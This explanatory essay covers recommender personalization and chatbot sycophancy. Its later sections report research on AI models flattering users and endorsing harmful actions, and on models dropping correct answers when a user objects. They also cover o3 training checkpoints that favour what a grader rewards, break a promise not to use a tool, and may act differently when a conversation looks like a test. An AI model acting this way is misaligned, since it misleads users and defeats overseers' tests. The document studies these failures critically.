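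The profiles contain something personal. In one test, a language model ranked five tracks, one of which the listener went on to play. The model scored 1 if it put that track first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. Its score averaged 0.66 with no profile, 0.78 with the listener's own and 0.48 with a stranger's, which was barely better than the 0.46 or so expected from random guessing.

Text profiles add much less to a system that already has the listener's behaviour. On a larger test of predicting future tracks, behaviour alone scored 0.956 on the same scale, the profile alone 0.937 and the two together 0.962. Only about 30% of users got better predictions than from behaviour alone. For search, the researchers report a gain of 2.2% relative to knowing nothing about the user. Behaviour alone gave 1.7%, so the text added about half a percentage point.

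The stronger argument for written profiles is that they give listeners control. After a request such as "more jazz", the share of the top 20 recommendations that fitted it rose from 56% to 74%. But "no electronic music" moved recommendations closer to electronic music. The recommender converts the profile into a vector that mainly records the text's topic, which is electronic music whether the listener asks for it or rejects it. Fazelnia and colleagues conclude that dislikes need a separate step, such as a filter that removes the unwanted genre after ranking. These tests measured whether recommendations moved in the requested direction, not whether listeners were happier with them.

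They also list short-term change as a weakness, although their experiment couldn't really test it. They regenerated profiles after three and seven days and found them almost unchanged, but about 95% of the underlying listening data hadn't changed either. It is reassuring that profiles stay stable when the data barely changes, but nobody yet knows how quickly they would adapt to a new parent who now needs lullabies.

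### Telling Facebook what to show

In October 2022 Facebook introduced simpler controls, the buttons "Show more" and "Show less", which it later renamed "Interested" and "Not interested". According to Popular Science's *You can now tell Facebook to stop feeding you posts you hate*, pressing one changed the ranking score of similar posts only temporarily. Few people press such buttons, so engineers at Meta (2022) first trained a model on likes, which are plentiful, and then adjusted it on button presses, which are more precise. For users who had never pressed either button, the model used their other behaviour to guess what they would have pressed.

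On 13 October 2026, Meta announced a feature called Your Algorithm for Facebook's feed and its short videos, Reels. Users add or remove interests by typing to a chatbot (Hutchinson, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*, 2026). Instagram and Threads already had a version (24matins, *L’algorithme de Facebook va désormais écouter vos consignes*, 2026). Users who mark a post "Interested" or "Not interested" may also get a follow-up question, which they can answer in their own words, and Meta says the feed can respond within the same session. Postoria's *Facebook's Your Algorithm* (2026), a guide for marketers, reports that language models interpret these answers alongside existing signals, such as viewing and engagement, and that Meta has published no formula for how much weight each gets.

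Whether the control works depends on that missing formula. A woman might ask for less celebrity gossip and more gardening, then open several gossip posts anyway.

### When an instruction and later clicks disagree

*CTRL-Rec* (2025) proposes ranking on engagement and on requests in ordinary language together, so that users gain control without losing the benefits of engagement-based ranking. The simplest way to combine them is another weighted sum:

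score = predicted engagement + λ × fit with her request

Suppose gossip posts have a predicted engagement of 0.8 and a fit of −1, and gardening posts have 0.5 and 0. With λ = 0.4, gossip scores 0.4 and gardening scores 0.5, so gardening ranks higher. She then opens the few gossip posts that still appear, and her predicted engagement with gossip rises to 0.95. Gossip now scores 0.55 and ranks above gardening again. She never withdrew her instruction, and she got no notice that it had stopped working.

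The clicks would justify this only if they were good evidence that she had changed her mind, and usually they aren't. People often ask for less of something because they find it hard to resist. Suppose someone who still wants less gossip opens 60% of the gossip posts she sees, and someone who has changed her mind opens 70%. If the system starts with a 10% probability that she has changed her mind, five opened posts in a row raise that probability to only 19%. If the system wrongly assumed that someone who still wants less gossip opens just 10% of the posts, two opened posts would raise it to 84%.

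Typing an instruction takes effort, and people do it only to change the feed, so an instruction should normally outrank clicks on the question it addresses. The recommender can still use clicks to infer what the instruction doesn't cover, such as whether she prefers roses or vegetables. If she keeps opening gossip for weeks, the feed can show a prompt asking whether she wants to keep the limit. Answering takes her a few seconds and provides far better evidence than another fifty clicks.

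A user's instruction to a recommender may be vaguer than she realised. A woman who asks for less politics may still want to know that the council plans to close her daughter's school. If she opens a post about it, that is a reason to narrow her instruction, but not to drop it. Requests also differ in how long they should last. A request for more football during a World Cup can fade on its own. But if someone recovering from an eating disorder asks never to see diet videos, a recommender that gradually starts showing them again without telling her could do her real harm. Even if she watches one late one night, that is no reason to bring them back.

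A user's instruction takes priority over her clicks, but that doesn't mean it takes priority over everyone else's interests. A feed based on what the Twitter participants said they wanted would have shown them fewer posts from their opponents but just as many insults about those opponents. A platform can reasonably leave out the insults, but it should tell users that it is applying its own standard.

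Outsiders can't yet tell how Facebook handles any of this. Meta could find out by making typed requests always override engagement for a random group of users, then asking everyone a month later whether their feed matched what they had asked for. If that group spent less time on Facebook but was more satisfied, as the model of impulsive viewing predicts for some kinds of content, Meta would have to decide whether it was trying to increase time spent or satisfaction.

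## Do chatbots trained on approval learn to please rather than help?

A chatbot's developer can ask people which answers they like instead of guessing from viewing time. But people sometimes like an answer because it agrees with them. Suppose the owner of the inbox shows a chatbot an angry email to her brother and asks whether it is fair. She might rate "Completely fair" higher than a reminder that he may not have seen her last message, even if the reminder would prevent an argument.

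Sycophancy means telling people what they like to hear at the cost of accuracy or of their interests. Training on approval could produce it in three steps:

1. People compare pairs of answers, and slightly more often than not they pick the one that agrees with the user.
2. A reward model fitted to those comparisons learns to score agreement a little higher.
3. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more common, and can make agreement far more common than the raters' mild preference for it would suggest.

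For example, suppose an agreeable answer beats an equally good candid one in 56% of comparisons, so the reward model scores it about 0.24 higher. If the starting model gives each kind of answer half the time, training with a weak drift penalty (λ = 0.1) would in theory raise the agreeable kind to 92%. Users would then get candid answers only 8% of the time, although raters preferred them in 44% of comparisons.

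### Do raters prefer agreement?

A classic Anthropic study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023), showed that five assistants of the time were sycophantic. The assistants praised an argument more when the user said she liked it. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", they often abandoned correct answers, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user attributed a poem to the wrong poet, the assistants used that name in their analysis, although they could name the right poet when asked.

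The team then looked for a cause in 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for helpfulness. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected the choice. No feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, but raters also favoured truthful answers.

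A reward model can learn to favor both helpful answers and pleasing ones, and it sometimes favors agreement over accuracy. The one used to train Claude 2 preferred a persuasive answer that endorsed a user's misconception to a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction with an explanation, but for the hardest misconceptions it still chose the sycophantic answer 45% of the time. Human raters also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder, so more ratings from non-experts might not fix this.

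The evidence for the third step is mixed. Two kinds of sycophancy, biased feedback and repeating users' mistakes, increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. But when Sharma and colleagues used the reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, some kinds decreased. Sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training had contributed.

Later work narrows down where raters reward agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with someone who is right is not sycophancy. Their team, at Meta, therefore judged whether each user's claim was valid before scoring how far each answer agreed with it. The table shows how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points:

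| Source of comparisons | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's paid raters | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena's volunteers | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment, raters in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement is therefore reasonable. Chatbot Arena's 23.4 is the worrying figure, because it means that voters there liked having their bad moral claims confirmed. The third dataset, designed to study diverse values, doesn't show this tendency, so developers can probably reduce the problem by changing whom they ask and how. Even a dataset full of valid claims carries some risk, because a reward model could learn from it to reward agreement in general.

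Replacing the raters with a language model doesn't remove the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write scoring rubrics for 20 attractive values, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." A small model trained on such rubrics for 1,000 steps wrongly agreed with users 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% under rubrics that favoured the opposite values. That 3-point gap, up from 0.3 points at step 10, is still small, and the researchers had picked values likely to produce it. Twenty values picked at random had effects in both directions.

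Comparing models before and after this kind of training gives more direct evidence. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models from five families. The tendency to abandon an answer when the user objects was largely absent from models that had only learned to predict text, but present in every version trained further. That further training includes imitating example answers as well as learning from preferences, so approval may not be the only cause.

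### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* called the updated model "overly flattering or agreeable" and said this happened because OpenAI had focused too much on short-term feedback. A longer company account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), added that the model had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

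The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data. One was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

As in a feed's ranking formula, changing the weights alone could make training favour flattery. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 0.4 above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering one 0.3 higher. With equal weights, the candid answer's total is 0.1 higher, but if the thumbs signal counts one and a half times as much, the flattering answer comes out 0.05 ahead. OpenAI hasn't published its real weights or an experiment that removed one change at a time, so its explanation remains an informed guess.

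OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. The model did well on the standard tests of behaviour, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. A trial with a small number of users also went well, as one would expect, because it relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. If the training signal didn't distinguish being liked from being helpful, the trial probably didn't either. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI chose the users' approval over the testers' impressions and released the update.

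OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to block releases over behaviour problems even when user trials look good, and to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

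### What flattery does to people

A flattering chatbot might do little harm if people discounted what it told them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested this with two experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) and added a third when they published the work in *Science* under the same title (2026).

The researchers first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o, endorsed what users had done. One set of questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose 2,000 posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be at fault, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average. In one case that The Decoder quotes, someone had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable", whereas the top human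 reply explained that visitors to such a park should take their rubbish home.

The models also endorsed a range of harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature, 47% of the time. That figure counts only answers that explicitly took a side, about a fifth of a typical model's answers, so it isn't the share of all the harmful plans that models encouraged. However, Cheng and colleagues report that their findings hold under other definitions.

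In the first two experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a conflict in which Reddit's users had judged them to be at fault, and read an answer that either affirmed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a sycophantic chatbot or a critical one. Participants then gave ratings on scales from 1 to 7:

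| Effect of the affirming answers | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

Participants also rated the affirming answers 9% to 15% higher in quality and trusted their source more. In the live chats, they were 13% more willing to return to the sycophantic chatbot. Some described sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair". Telling people that an answer came from an AI made them trust it less, but did not significantly reduce its effect on their judgement.

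The random assignment makes this good evidence that a single conversation can change how people see a dispute. The size of the effect is harder to interpret because there was no neutral chatbot, so some of the difference could come from the critical chatbot making people more apologetic. In the live chats, nobody had established that the participants were at fault, so some may have been right not to apologise. The experiments also measured people's intentions immediately afterwards and did not check whether they acted on them.

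Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to fix a fault that users like. The GPT-4o update partly supports this argument, since it did well in OpenAI's user trial. But OpenAI withdrew it within days, so a company can have reasons to act when flattery becomes obvious. Milder flattery that keeps people coming back is less likely to force a withdrawal.

### Does knowing the user make it worse?

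A chatbot with memory can store what its user is proud of and whom she blames for her problems, which gives it more to agree with. OpenAI reported that memory had worsened the effects of sycophancy in some cases, but said it had no evidence that this happened broadly.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of ordinary conversations between 38 students and a chatbot. They then asked five models about ten personal conflicts in which the narrator was at fault, with and without context from those conversations. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't hint that the narrator had done something wrong. Without context, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave such answers 30% of the time. Adding a memory profile summarised from a student's conversations raised that by about 45 percentage points. The increase was 33 points for Claude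 Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini, while GPT-5.1 showed no significant change.

The raw conversations affected the first three models much less, by between 2 and 12 points. The profiles came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may matter more than the information in the profiles. If so, developers could keep the memory and reword the instruction.

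Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, including Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on about 3,300 messages written to invite undeserved agreement. When given no personal information about the user, the models agreed inappropriately between 0.2% and 48% of the time, depending on the model. The low end of that range shows that sycophancy isn't an unavoidable result of current training methods. The models gave in more often to users who seemed closed to disagreement (34% on average) than to users who seemed open to it (14%), so someone who wants an honest opinion has some reason to say so.

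Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the user's message increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models. The average increase was 7 points, with a range from 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the extra text alone didn't cause the increase. However, the users were invented, and each message was written to elicit agreement with the user described. Real profiles may have less effect, because most of what they contain has nothing to do with the question.

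### Telling adaptation from flattery

People often want a chatbot to adapt to them. A beginner and an engineer need different explanations of the same fault, and someone whose father has just died may want comfort before advice about the will. In its first account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI argued that no single default personality could suit the 500 million people who then used ChatGPT each week, and promised them more control over it. Training a model to resist its users could also go too far, since a chatbot that disputes correct claims is no more accurate than one that accepts false ones.

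The difference lies in which part of the answer changes. A user's wishes can properly decide the tone, the examples and the level of detail, and also the goal, if it is hers to choose. They have no bearing on whether her sum is right. A tester can therefore change one fact about the user and check what changes with it:

| What the tester changes | What may change in the answer | What should stay the same |
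|---|---|---|
| Whether the user wrote the essay | Warmth, and which points come first | The faults it identifies and how serious they are |
| Which side of a quarrel the user is on | Advice on what to do next | Who was at fault, if the facts are the same |
| Whether a profile of the user is present | Vocabulary and examples | Whether it corrects a false claim |
| Whether she objects without giving a reason | An answer that was little more than a guess | An answer with strong support |
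| Whether she "remembers" a conversation that never took place | How gently it tells her | That it has no record of it |

The feedback test that Sharma and colleagues used resembles the first row, but it measured only whether the feedback became more positive. A teacher who spoke kindly to a nervous student but still pointed out every mistake would fail it. Comparing the faults listed in each piece of feedback would be fairer. The last row comes from *OP-Bench* (2026), which tests chatbots with false memories as well as factual errors and moral disputes.

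A user's objection is some evidence that the chatbot's answer is wrong, so changing the answer can be reasonable. Suppose users object to 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. If the chatbot was 60% sure of its answer, an objection should reduce that to 27%, and it should probably reconsider. If it was 95% sure, it should still be 83% sure and keep its answer. A chatbot that weighed the evidence would therefore give up its guesses much more often than its firm answers. Yao and colleagues found that when the objection named an alternative, most models with later training gave up guesses and firm answers equally often, which looks much more like deference than learning.

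Tests for sycophancy also have to penalize unwarranted disagreement, because a model that contradicted everyone would never agree inappropriately. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore label strong challenges to valid claims as a separate fault. Their automated judge matched the majority verdict of three of the researchers on 92% of 299 answers. Someone must still decide which claims deserve correction, and for quarrels the standard is often the opinion of Reddit users. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, object that research on sycophancy doesn't evaluate how people perceive the answers. Testers could ask users about the answers right after the conversation and again a month later, when a user who emailed her brother, for example, would know how he took it.

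### Pleasing the grader

A model can learn to please the grader that scores its answers during training, as well as the user. The grader may be a reward model or an automatic check. A model that has learned to do whatever the grader rewards will look helpful as long as the grader rewards helpfulness. To distinguish it from a model that has learned to help, researchers need a case where the grader rewards something other than what the people the model serves want.

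Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, created such cases with versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 saved at different stages of one training run. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety group Apollo Research, trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards one style of code and users who prefer another. For the second copy, they swapped the preferences. The measure is

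grader gap = rate of a style when the grader favours it − rate when the other party does

A model that ignored both parties would have a gap of about zero, and one that served its users would have a negative gap. The choices were trivial, such as single or double quotation marks, so that neither option was better in itself. Across 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training, whether the other party was the users or OpenAI's leadership. Gaps between parties other than the grader changed much less.

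The same method worked for honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then could finish its task only by using it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the full paper, gives the share of runs in which it broke the promise:

| Stage of training | Documents describe a grader that rewards finishing the task | Documents describe a grader that rewards honesty |
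|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents attributed the opposite preference to OpenAI's leadership. So the late version was most honest when its developers supposedly wanted the task finished at any cost.

These versions of o3 had received no safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that people used. The figures also come from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues note that a model might follow graders in coding but try to please the user in ordinary conversation, which they did not test.

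Their result still matters for anyone trying to train flattery out of a chatbot. If a developer starts rewarding candour, a model that has learned to produce whatever the grader rewards will become candid in conversations that look likely to be graded, and so will pass the sycophancy tests. Its answer about the angry email could then depend on whether the conversation looks like a test.
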